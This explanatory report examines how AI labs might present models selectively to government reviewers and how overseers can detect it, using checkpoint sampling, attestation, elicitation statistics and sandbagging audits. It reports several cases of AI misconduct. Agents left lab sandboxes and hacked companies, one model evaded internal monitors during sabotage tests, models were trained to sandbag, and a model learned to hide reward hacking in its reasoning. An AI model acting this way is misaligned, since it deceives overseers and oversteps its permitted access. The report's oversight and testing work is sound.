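### What can change, and how cheaply

Weights are only one part of an AI product. The lab also writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), connects tools such as a web browser, sets filters, and limits how much computing the model may use on each task. The table ranks these parts from quickest to slowest to change, using rough time estimates.

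| What can differ | Example of a change | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget per task | Stop the model sooner | Minutes |
| System prompt | Tell the model to avoid security topics | Minutes |
| Filters, monitoring, account rules | Block more requests from new accounts | Minutes to hours |
| Tools | Take away internet access | Hours to days |
| Checkpoint | Serve another saved version | Hours to days, if the lab already has it |
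| Refusal training | Train the model to decline more requests | Days to weeks |
| Abilities | Train the model further on hacking tasks | Weeks to months |

A later update can change any of these after officials have finished their review.

The German banks made their largest temporary changes to securities, which they could easily sell and buy back. If labs behave the same way, the largest temporary changes will be in the top three rows. The computing budget is easy to overlook. AISI measures it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In one set of tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. It warns that this understates what models can do. In its network simulations it allows up to 100 million, and scores were still rising at that limit. A lab could therefore demonstrate a model on the smaller budget and sell it with one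 40 times larger, without changing the weights.

The comparison with banks doesn't hold for the later rows of the table. A bank that sells a bond needs money to buy it back, but a lab that retrains a model can keep the old copy at almost no cost and switch back to it after the review. So even though retraining is expensive, an overseer can't assume that a change to the weights is permanent in the way the banks' changes to their lending were.

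Two customers may also get different behaviour from the same model on the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Government testers who send hacking requests all day from one account look much like high-risk users. If OpenAI's systems flag them, the testers will measure the stricter behaviour and may conclude that every customer gets it. The simplest precaution is to test from several accounts with different histories.

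There may not be a single release version, because companies use A/B testing, in which they give different versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for A/B testing, but an official who has reviewed one version knows little about another unless the lab describes how they differ.

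### Two versions, two questions

Officials need to know both what a model can do and what its users can get it to do, and no single version shows both. A version with reduced safeguards shows what the model can do, which matters if someone steals the weights, finds a way around the safeguards or works at the lab. The release version shows how much of that ability ordinary customers can use.

According to NIST's May announcement, CAISI receives versions of models with reduced safeguards before release, and its agreements also allow it to assess models after release. NIST did not say how often CAISI also receives the release version, or how often it has reassessed a model after launch. AISI also tests with safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

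The White House temporarily asked labs to keep unreleased models from AISI because it wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If the request had lasted, AISI could still have tested the released versions, but it might not have learned early what the models could do without safeguards.

A test of the release version has to cover the full product, not just the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a persistent user can keep rewording a refused request. If each new wording had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 wordings would get through 83 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's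 monitoring may catch the user long before the twentieth. Officials can measure how often persistent users succeed only by making repeated attempts against the full product with the monitoring switched on.

A lab can switch off a filter, but to remove refusals trained into the weights it has to retrain the model or supply a checkpoint from before the refusal training. Either version could be less able than the product. Officials can check by giving the stripped version and the release version the same harmless tasks. Suppose the release version solves 80 per cent of 400 programming problems and the stripped version solves 70 per cent. Luck alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so a low hacking score for the stripped version would not show that the product is harmless.

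Safeguards can also improve between testing and sale. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they returned. Earlier test results for the safeguards no longer applied to the product, though those for the models' underlying abilities may still have been valid.

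### Months of use before the review

Under the August framework, officials reportedly told labs to submit models as close to launch as possible. This should prevent a repeat of what happened with Mythos Preview, when the tested version was weaker than the one in use. But by then, a lab may already have used the model internally for weeks or months to write code, run experiments and test other models. During that time, the model may have had fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to valuable systems.

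The Hugging Face attack shows how much a late review can miss. Nolan reports that two OpenAI security researchers traced it to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. GPT-5.6 went to its first partners on 26 June, so even a full 30-day review before that would have started only on 27 May, weeks after the first notes. A review of GPT-5.6 also might not have covered the unreleased prototype that took part in the attack with it.

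Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic said that its own incidents lacked the safeguards it ships with its public models, which would have added a layer of defence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be true, but then anyone reviewing the release version would have learned little about what the models did inside the lab.

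The framework may limit company employees' access to the models during the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nolan takes this to mean that a company could not freely use its own frontier model while the government evaluates it.

If the limit covers every copy, staff cannot use the model for up to 30 days of review, but the limit does not apply to the months before. It also gives the lab a reason to submit late, because its engineers lose access to their best model during the review. If the limit covers only the copy under review, staff can keep using another copy. It is unclear from the published accounts which reading is right, or whether officials can read the logs of who uses the models.

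Since September, OpenAI has described some of its controls on internal use of its models. A new model must pass an evaluation of its behaviour before staff can use it, and the company monitors everything its models do internally, including their written reasoning. These controls are in use, but OpenAI designs them, runs them and judges the results. An overseer who saw the results would learn about the period of internal use, which a pre-launch review leaves out.

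### Fingerprints, attestation and signed lists

The most exact way to tell whether two sets of weights are identical is to compare their cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes. A standard program reads the whole file and produces a short string, typically 64 characters long. If the lab changes even one of the model's billions of numbers, the program produces a completely different string. An official records the fingerprint when the review begins and later compares it with the fingerprint of the model on sale. The lab can share the fingerprint without revealing the weights.

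Software companies routinely use fingerprints to check downloads. For models under government review, fingerprints appear to be only a proposal, since neither CAISI's announcement nor the press reports on the August framework mention them. They also miss all the easy changes at the top of the table unless the lab fingerprints the system prompt, filter settings and budget too. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, because labs often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes every fingerprint but may barely affect behaviour.

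A fingerprint identifies a file but does not show that customers are using the model in it, so a lab could show officials one file while running another. Attestation is meant to show which model is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The overseer sends the computer a random number. The chip measures the software and weights it has loaded, then uses the key to sign the measurement together with the random number. The overseer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, compares the measurement with the fingerprint on file, and checks the random number to make sure the answer is not an old one.

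Attestation is already in commercial use. Nvidia offers it on recent data-centre chips, and Apple uses it so that an iPhone sends data for some AI tasks only to servers running software that Apple has opened to inspection. Its use in government checks on frontier models is at most at the pilot stage. Attesting one computer doesn't show what is running on the thousands of others that serve customers, so an overseer would need to request proof from randomly chosen machines or alongside randomly chosen answers. Filters often run on separate computers, which would need attestation too. The method also fails if a flaw in the chip lets its owner forge a signature.

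Where neither technique is available, officials can ask for a signed list of differences. The lab lists the checkpoint, system prompt, filters, tools, budget and account rules for the test and release versions, explains each difference, and has a senior manager sign the list. American carmakers' applications for an emissions certificate are similar. Arena has a simpler version, which requires a lab to promise to release the identical model. As far as the public record shows, a signed list is still only a proposal for national-security reviews.

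A list takes little effort to make and covers the parts that fingerprints usually miss. A lab could still leave something out, as Volkswagen did. But today a lab can say nothing about its filters without lying, whereas a manager who knowingly signs a false list has made a specific claim that officials can later check against the logs.

### Sampling earlier checkpoints

If a model's score on a hacking test rises from 20 to 28 to 35 per cent over successive checkpoints, then drops to 12 per cent just before submission, officials have reason to ask why. The drop may have an innocent explanation, since late refusal training can lower such a score. Testing a version of the model with its refusal training removed would help show whether it does.

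Suppose a lab saves 12 successive checkpoints and has altered 2 of them to hide an ability, and the overseer picks 3 at random. The chance that all 3 picks miss the altered checkpoints is 10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10, or 6/11. The overseer therefore has a 5/11 chance, or about 45 per cent, of examining at least one altered checkpoint.

| Checkpoints sampled, out of 12 | Chance of examining at least one of the 2 altered ones |
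|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 6 | 77% |
| 11 | 100% |

Officials can examine an altered checkpoint without noticing the alteration. If their tests recognise an altered checkpoint only half the time, a sample of three gives them about a 24 per cent chance of exposing the lab. Their odds are better if the lab altered only the version it submitted, because then any unaltered checkpoint from late in training can reveal the ability that the submitted one seems to lack.

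The order of events matters as much as the sample size. The lab should give the overseer a fingerprint of each checkpoint on the day it is saved, and the overseer should wait until training ends to choose the dates whose checkpoints it will examine. Otherwise the lab could alter those checkpoints after learning which ones were chosen. Surprise reference dates give bank supervisors the same protection. The lab could still hide a checkpoint by never submitting its fingerprint, so the overseer would also need to compare the list of fingerprints with the lab's training logs.

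AISI tested Mythos Preview in two rounds, which shows that a lab can give an outside body more than one checkpoint. But there is no sign that AISI chose the dates, and letting overseers sample checkpoints is still only a proposal. The reported American instruction to leave out early checkpoints would narrow access. Labs also have a fair security objection, because each copy they send out could be stolen. Officials could address this by running their tests on the lab's own computers, but they would then depend more on attestation to know which model they were testing.

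### After release

Once a model is on sale, an overseer can test it much as the West Virginia team tested rented cars. Officials can buy ordinary accounts, repeat the tasks from the review and compare the results. They should do this more than once, on dates the lab can't predict, because the lab can update the model at any time.

The number of tasks limits what spot checks can detect. Suppose a model refused 91.5 per cent of dangerous requests during the review, and the lab then loosened its filters and the rate fell to 85 per cent. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 100 requests in each round, but would be very unlikely to with 500. A handful of spot checks would therefore catch a lab that removed a safeguard but not one that weakened it slightly.

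Some retesting already takes place. CAISI's agreements provide for it, and Arena compares released models with those it ranked earlier. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a replica of one of its incidents, which shows how a real failure can become a standard test for later versions. Retesting cannot cover models that a lab uses only internally. It also fails if the lab recognises the officials' accounts and gives them the reviewed version while giving everyone else a different one, much as Volkswagen's software changed how cars ran when it detected that they were on test rollers.

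Records of real use cover far more situations than any test. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, so it has data that officials could compare with the results they saw before launch. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The American framework has no process for public reports of incidents before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September. American officials who want to make this comparison therefore depend on what each lab volunteers.

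OpenAI reported that in simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. An official with access to the monitoring records could check whether flags per thousand real tasks also halved once staff began using Astra. If they barely fell, the simulation overstated Astra's improvement.

Even if flags did halve, the official would need to know how much the monitors miss. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect. To check, officials could plant known examples of misbehaviour among the records and count how many the monitors catch for each model.

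## How can testers find abilities that a demonstration leaves out?

Before release, officials have no records of real use to compare with a lab's claims, so they have to judge a model's abilities from tests. A model that fails a dangerous task in front of them may still be able to do it. How much they can learn from the failure depends on the number of runs and who chose them.

### What five failures prove

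If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 per cent of runs, the chance that five randomly chosen runs all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For twenty runs, it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Suppose an official initially thinks the model is equally likely to have this success rate or to be unable to do the task at all. After five failures, the official should put the chance that the model has the 20 per cent success rate at about 25 per cent, and after twenty, at about 1 per cent.

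These figures hold only if nobody chose which runs to show. A lab with 50 runs on file would have about 40 failures to choose from, so it could show five failures whether or not the model was dangerous. The official would learn almost nothing from them and should stay at 50 per cent. Even if the model succeeded nine times in ten, the lab would have a 57 per cent chance of finding at least five failures among its 50 runs.

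An early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated attack on a company. Anyone who wanted to make the model look harmless could have shown only five of the seven failures. An official who picked five of the ten runs at random would have had a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

If a model fails every attempt, testers can estimate an upper limit on its success rate. The table gives the success rate at which a model would fail every attempt only one time in twenty.

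| Runs, all of them failures | Success rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 20 | Up to 14% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

Even if a model succeeds at a task only 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who can run it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To see what a persistent attacker would see, a tester needs about as many runs as the attacker can make.

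Testers can learn more from each run by recording how many steps the model completed. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the company attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished, so it would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test, the same as a model that completed no steps. Small improvements at each step also greatly raise the chance of finishing. A model that gets through each of 32 steps 90 per cent of the time finishes 3 per cent of its runs, while one that does so 96 per cent of the time finishes 27 per cent.

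### Fixing the test in advance

A lab can also miss or hide an ability by repeating a test until the model fails every run. Suppose it runs the model five times, sees a success, changes a minor setting and runs it five more times. If the true success rate stays at 20 per cent, the lab has an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one batch of five straight failures within five batches. It can then present that batch as the final test, and staff may honestly believe that the new setting caused the failures.

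An overseer should agree with the lab on the tasks, set-up, scoring and number of runs before testing starts, and should afterwards get the logs of every run, including any that someone stopped early. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its hardest simulated network, an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The other eleven had all succeeded, so the missing run hardly matters. But if a model succeeded in 2 of 20 runs and the lab discarded both successes as technical faults, officials would see 18 failures and no successes.

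The same runs can produce very different scores depending on the scoring rule, so a lab can quote whichever figure suits its audience. A model that solves a challenge one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside tester Irregular, states that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. For another set of tasks, which involved finding unknown flaws in real systems, the report gives average success rates of 63 per cent for easy challenges, 30 for medium and 39 for hard.

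Irregular's figures also give a reason not to let a lab stop at the easy tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. Those differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail hard ones.

The arithmetic also assumes that one run does not affect the next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress a different model had made against the same target, which made its run faster and cheaper. A tester who doesn't restore the network after every run may count one break-in several times.

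### Why weak effort looks like a safe model

Even a complete set of logs covers only what the lab tried. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and computing budget that suit a model best. If nobody puts much work into this search, a model with an ability gets a low score, just like a model without it.

Suppose a model succeeds in 40 per cent of runs with the best set-up, but a poor prompt, a missing tool and a small computing budget each halve that rate. With all three, it succeeds in only 5 per cent of runs, and a tester who runs it 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no success. With the best set-up, that chance would be about 1 in 27,000.

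A lab can get a low score on dangerous tasks without hiding anything, by giving them to a small team with an old set-up while its best engineers work on the tests that customers read about. Officials can ask how many hours and how much computing the lab used for each set of tests, and how the score changed as those amounts grew. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, as in AISI's network simulations, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

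Even good testers can underestimate a model's abilities. According to The Decoder, AISI acknowledges that it may slightly underestimate models with downloadable weights because it did not tune those models for its tests. The tests also can't distinguish a model that lacks hacking skills from one that loses track of a long plan. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) cautioned that it was not highly confident in its own efforts to draw out the relevant abilities.

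One way to handle the uncertainty is to require precautions unless a lab can show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for cyber risk if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before the release of Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that level, and it increased its testing of safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had reached it. Under this rule, a lab that makes only a weak effort to elicit an ability has not ruled it out and must still take precautions. The rule works only if someone outside the lab can judge whether the effort was good enough.

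### AISI's hardest network

In December 2026 AISI published the results of a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Each of AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy planted none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

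| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The builders had planted no route, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, since a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve less than one time in twenty.

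GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the network was not simply easy. It also shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. The White House had cleared Sol's family for release in July, and by mid-November AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that solved the network in every run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand AI models for much longer. Testers can now measure further progress on it only by time and cost.

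AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. An overseer with 30 days of access therefore has plenty of time to run such a test, but not enough to build one. Officials who wait for a model to arrive before designing their hardest tasks will have to use easier ones or borrow the lab's.

The test has limits that matter for policy. Besides the missing safeguards, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other labs' models. Until then, the results can't show whether OpenAI is ahead.

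The lack of a security team may be the most important of these limits. Suppose defenders have a 10 per cent chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then succeed about 20 per cent of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 1 per cent. The real figures could be much higher or lower, because nobody measured how detectable the attacks were. AISI had already noted that its earlier networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert, and RAND recommends including active defenders in such tests. At $168 an attempt, an attacker can afford to try again, though each attempt may also alert the defenders.

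### Models that can recognise a test

A model may not try equally hard in a test and in real use, although everything so far assumes that it does. Test tasks are often tidier than real work, with a clear goal and all the necessary files in one place, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested. This ability, called test awareness, matters to officials if it leads the model to behave more cautiously, or perform worse, than it would for a customer.

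Testers can measure test awareness by asking a model to sort examples from tests and from real use. This shows whether the model can tell them apart, but not whether it behaves differently when tested. To check that, testers need pairs of tasks that require the same skill and differ only in how realistic they look. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10 of 500 runs in an artificial setting and in 30 of 500 in a realistic one. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance, so officials should distrust the lower figure even if the model never mentioned a test.

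Sandbagging, or performing below one's ability on a test, can also happen by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. Demonstrations will then seem to confirm that the ability is gone. The paper also cites earlier work in which frontier models recognised that they were being evaluated and behaved differently as a result.

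Labs have begun to report on the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is a good sign, but the lab is still judging whether its own tests can be trusted.

### Can investigators catch a model that underperforms?

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested detection methods in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag, or perform below their ability, unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three models did not sandbag, though the red team had given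 two of them odd but harmless habits. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. In the main game, it had judged only one of the five models correctly after 160 hours of work. It accused all three ordinary models and was confident that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit for release. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and finished with two of the five correct.

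| Method | Result on the sandbagging models | Result on the ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious about Cedar, some clues about Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little effect on Cedar, an 8-point rise for Oak on hacking | Some scores rose as much or more |
| Reading internal activity for signs of deception | Clear signal for Cedar, none for Oak | False alarms |
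| Training on one correct example of the task | Restored full performance in both | Some scores also rose |
| Training on examples of a different task | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak | Some scores also rose |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement | – |

The best method was to train the suspect model on one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task. If a model really lacks an ability, one example should teach it little, but it may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. Cedar's scores jumped after this training, and the blue team changed its mind about Cedar. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

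That rise was much larger than the 13 points Oak had been hiding, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to how much ability a model was hiding. One ordinary model gained 10 points on difficult science questions after the same kind of training, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it.

The false alarms came from reasonable habits of mind. One of the ordinary models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team knew to be trustworthy and was using for comparison. The red team had only padded the copy to make it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a big model, found Yew's failures suspicious, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent. The team may have overstated its confidence, because the rules rewarded confident verdicts. In another case, an automated reader suggested that a model that scored 49.9 per cent had aimed for a score neither too weak nor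 too strong.

Suppose 5 of every 100 models sandbag, and a method catches all 5 but also flags a fifth of the other 95. Officials would flag 24 models, 19 of them wrongly. A flag is therefore a good reason to run more tests but a very poor basis for an accusation.

The contest may have been harder than real life in some ways and easier in others. A red team that trains a model to deceive is a reasonable model of a dishonest developer, but accidental sandbagging could be easier to spot. The training method may also work less well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. Both sandbaggers came from Llama 3.3 70B, which is far behind today's best models. Ten models across two games are too few to estimate how often any method works. The rules also barred the blue team from comparing a suspect with the model the red team had started from. An overseer with access to earlier checkpoints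 could make that comparison, which might well have exposed Cedar at once.

### Four kinds of test compared

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Whether the lab prepared for known questions | Loses its value once the content leaks | Test access and a supply of new tasks |
| Realistic test | Whether good behaviour continues outside artificial settings | Slow to build, and may cause real harm | Test access and the product's normal tools |
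| Further training | Abilities the model has but does not show | Also raises the scores of ordinary models | The weights, or a lab willing to run the training |
| Inspection of internal activity | Signs of deception where the answers look normal | False alarms, and results that are hard to check | The weights |

A held-out test, whose content the lab has not seen, is the cheapest of the four and prevents the kind of preparation KPMG did with leaked inspection lists, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. A realistic test is harder to recognise but can be dangerous. When AISI gave models internet access in July, they acted against real people and organisations. Testers can get part of the benefit more safely by varying one condition at a time, as regulators did in off-cycle tests of cars.

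If officials mainly want to know what a model can do, further training is the strongest method, and they have less need to decide whether the model was sandbagging. Someone who steals the weights can also train the model, so an ability that appears after training on one example is a real risk even if the model was never hiding it. Many of the "false alarms" in the AISI study therefore matter less to an overseer than they did to the blue team. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training in the short term to remove possible sandbagging, and leave reliable detection to further research.

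Testers who have access to a model may not have permission to train it. The lab could do the training on its own computers with an example from the overseer, but the overseer would then have to retire that task. The tester also needs a correct solution. Taylor and colleagues got theirs from a stronger model, but there is no stronger model than the most capable one in the world, so human experts would have to write the example. This could take them weeks for a new kind of attack on a hardened network.

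Inspecting a model's internal activity is the nearest equivalent to reading a car's engine software, but it is much less precise. The blue team used probes, simple statistical tools that learn to distinguish a model's internal activity during honest statements from its activity during dishonest ones. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar in the first phase, when almost all the other evidence pointed the other way, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them. It had some reason for doubt, because harmless habits of speech also triggered the probes and nobody could show exactly what they were measuring. Officials could reasonably use probes to decide which models need further training or a closer look at the records, but it would be premature to clear a model because probes did not flag it.

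### When a penalty hides the fault

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers another way to notice trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that a second model could spot reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, by reading this reasoning. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions, even when the model doing the reading was the weaker one. But they warn that if a lab uses signs of reward hacking in the reasoning to correct a model, the model may learn to hide them.

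Google found an example in its own records. In a small training run outside any released model, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
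| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had probably grown, but an official who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

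In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the change in the first run, although one small pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

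A lab could make the same mistake in good faith and then brief officials on the falling number of warning signs. Officials given such a figure should ask whether any stage of training rewarded or punished the model's reasoning, even by accident. They should also ask for a count of the behaviour that includes cases the model didn't mention. Google could see the shortcuts that went unmentioned only because it had also examined the solutions.

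Some warning signs also can't be detected until someone invents the right test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Overseers who keep access to older models can run new tests on them to see which of their earlier conclusions still hold.

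## What can an overseer without legal powers obtain, and what needs a law?

Officials can take some of the measures that would expose selective presentation on their own, such as writing a hard test. Other measures, such as reading a lab's logs or training its model, require either a law or the lab's permission, which a lab with something to hide can refuse.

| Officials can do this alone | They can bargain for this | This needs a law |
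|---|---|---|
| Treat an unexplained gap as bad news | Logs of every test run | A right to see models and records |
| Write their own tasks and keep them secret | Samples of earlier checkpoints | Penalties for misleading omissions |
| Pool results with allied institutes | Interviews with the staff who ran the tests | Protection for staff who report what officials did not see |

### Asking about what is missing

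In Dye's theory, a lab can keep a bad result quiet because its audience doesn't know whether it ran the test, but officials can ask. If staff say truthfully that a model usually fails a break-in exercise, an official can ask how many times anyone at the lab ran the exercise, on which versions, and how many attempts succeeded. If 6 of 50 succeeded, the lab must report that, lie or decline to answer. Lying may be a crime, and declining looks worse than never having raised the subject. If officials put the same written questions to every lab, they can also see when only one lab leaves an answer blank.

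Officials can rule out lower success rates by pooling their test results. If CAISI and its British counterpart each see 150 failures and no successes, each can rule out a success rate much above 2 per cent, and together they can rule out a rate much above 1 per cent, provided they tested the same version equally well. They can also check whether the lab told them both the same thing.

CAISI can't decide on pooling by itself, because the White House controls what it may share. In 2026 Washington asked labs to withhold models from the British institute, which showed how easily politics can interrupt such cooperation. Conner lists as an open question whether the August framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

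### What officials can offer in return

Overseers can offer labs things they want, such as government contracts, secret information about attackers and early word that no agency will object to a launch. In return, they can ask for logs, checkpoints and interviews. Labs will sometimes agree to this kind of access, as OpenAI did when it shared transcripts after the Hugging Face attack.

Interviews take the fewest resources of these and can reveal things no file contains, such as which result surprised the team or why someone stopped a run early. They work best without a manager in the room, and the lab has to release its staff in writing from their confidentiality agreements for the interviews.

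When officials have to bargain for evidence, a lab with damaging evidence has the most reason to refuse, but officials may not learn much from its refusal. Suppose 10 per cent of labs are hiding something and always refuse to hand over their logs, and 20 per cent of honest labs also refuse, to protect trade secrets. A lab that refuses then has a 36 per cent chance of hiding something. If officials offer to read the logs on the lab's premises and take no copies, perhaps only 2 per cent of honest labs will still refuse. The chance that a refusing lab is hiding something then rises to 85 per cent, so offering secure standard terms helps officials even when a lab rejects them.

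A purchase contract can give officials legal protection that a briefing lacks. If a lab sells a model to the government and certifies its test results in the contract, the False Claims Act may apply to its invoices. The Supreme Court held in 2016, in a case about a mental-health clinic, that a contractor can be liable under the act for a misleading half-truth. The government can recover three times its loss, and an employee who brings the case can receive up to 30 per cent of the money. But the act doesn't cover labs that sell nothing to the government, or claims unrelated to payment.

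### When is a misleading briefing a crime?

The main federal law against lying to officials is section 1001 of the criminal code, which carries up to five years in prison. It covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The speaker does not have to be under oath, and the law can cover statements made in a voluntary briefing. An employee who told CAISI that a model had never completed a break-in, while knowing that it had completed six, could face charges.

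The law is much weaker against true statements that mislead. Section 1001 also forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose it. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out two concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had asked his agency's ethics office about a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He had not mentioned Abramoff's interest in properties the agency managed. The court held that choosing to give the government some information does not create a duty to disclose everything. A lab that gives a voluntary briefing is in much the same position.

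The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told the people collecting its loans that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The court held unanimously that a law against false statements to certain financial bodies doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 is worded differently and also covers "fraudulent" statements, so prosecutors may find it slightly easier to charge misleading statements under it. A case against a lab that had shown officials five real failures would still be hard to bring.

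Members of Congress have even less protection. In matters before the legislature, section 1001 mainly covers paperwork, such as claims for payment, and authorised investigations or reviews. It may not cover the classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to House committee staff in April.

Officials can make up for some of this by pressing for exact answers. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Samuel Bronston, who had been asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The court thought the questioner should have followed up. If an official asks whether a model can break into a network and is told that the released version refuses such requests, the official should ask again about every other version.

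Investors have more legal protection against misleading omissions than national-security officials do. Under securities rules, a company selling shares may not leave out a material fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. A lab that gave both groups the same half-true account of its model could be liable to its shareholders but not to the officials.

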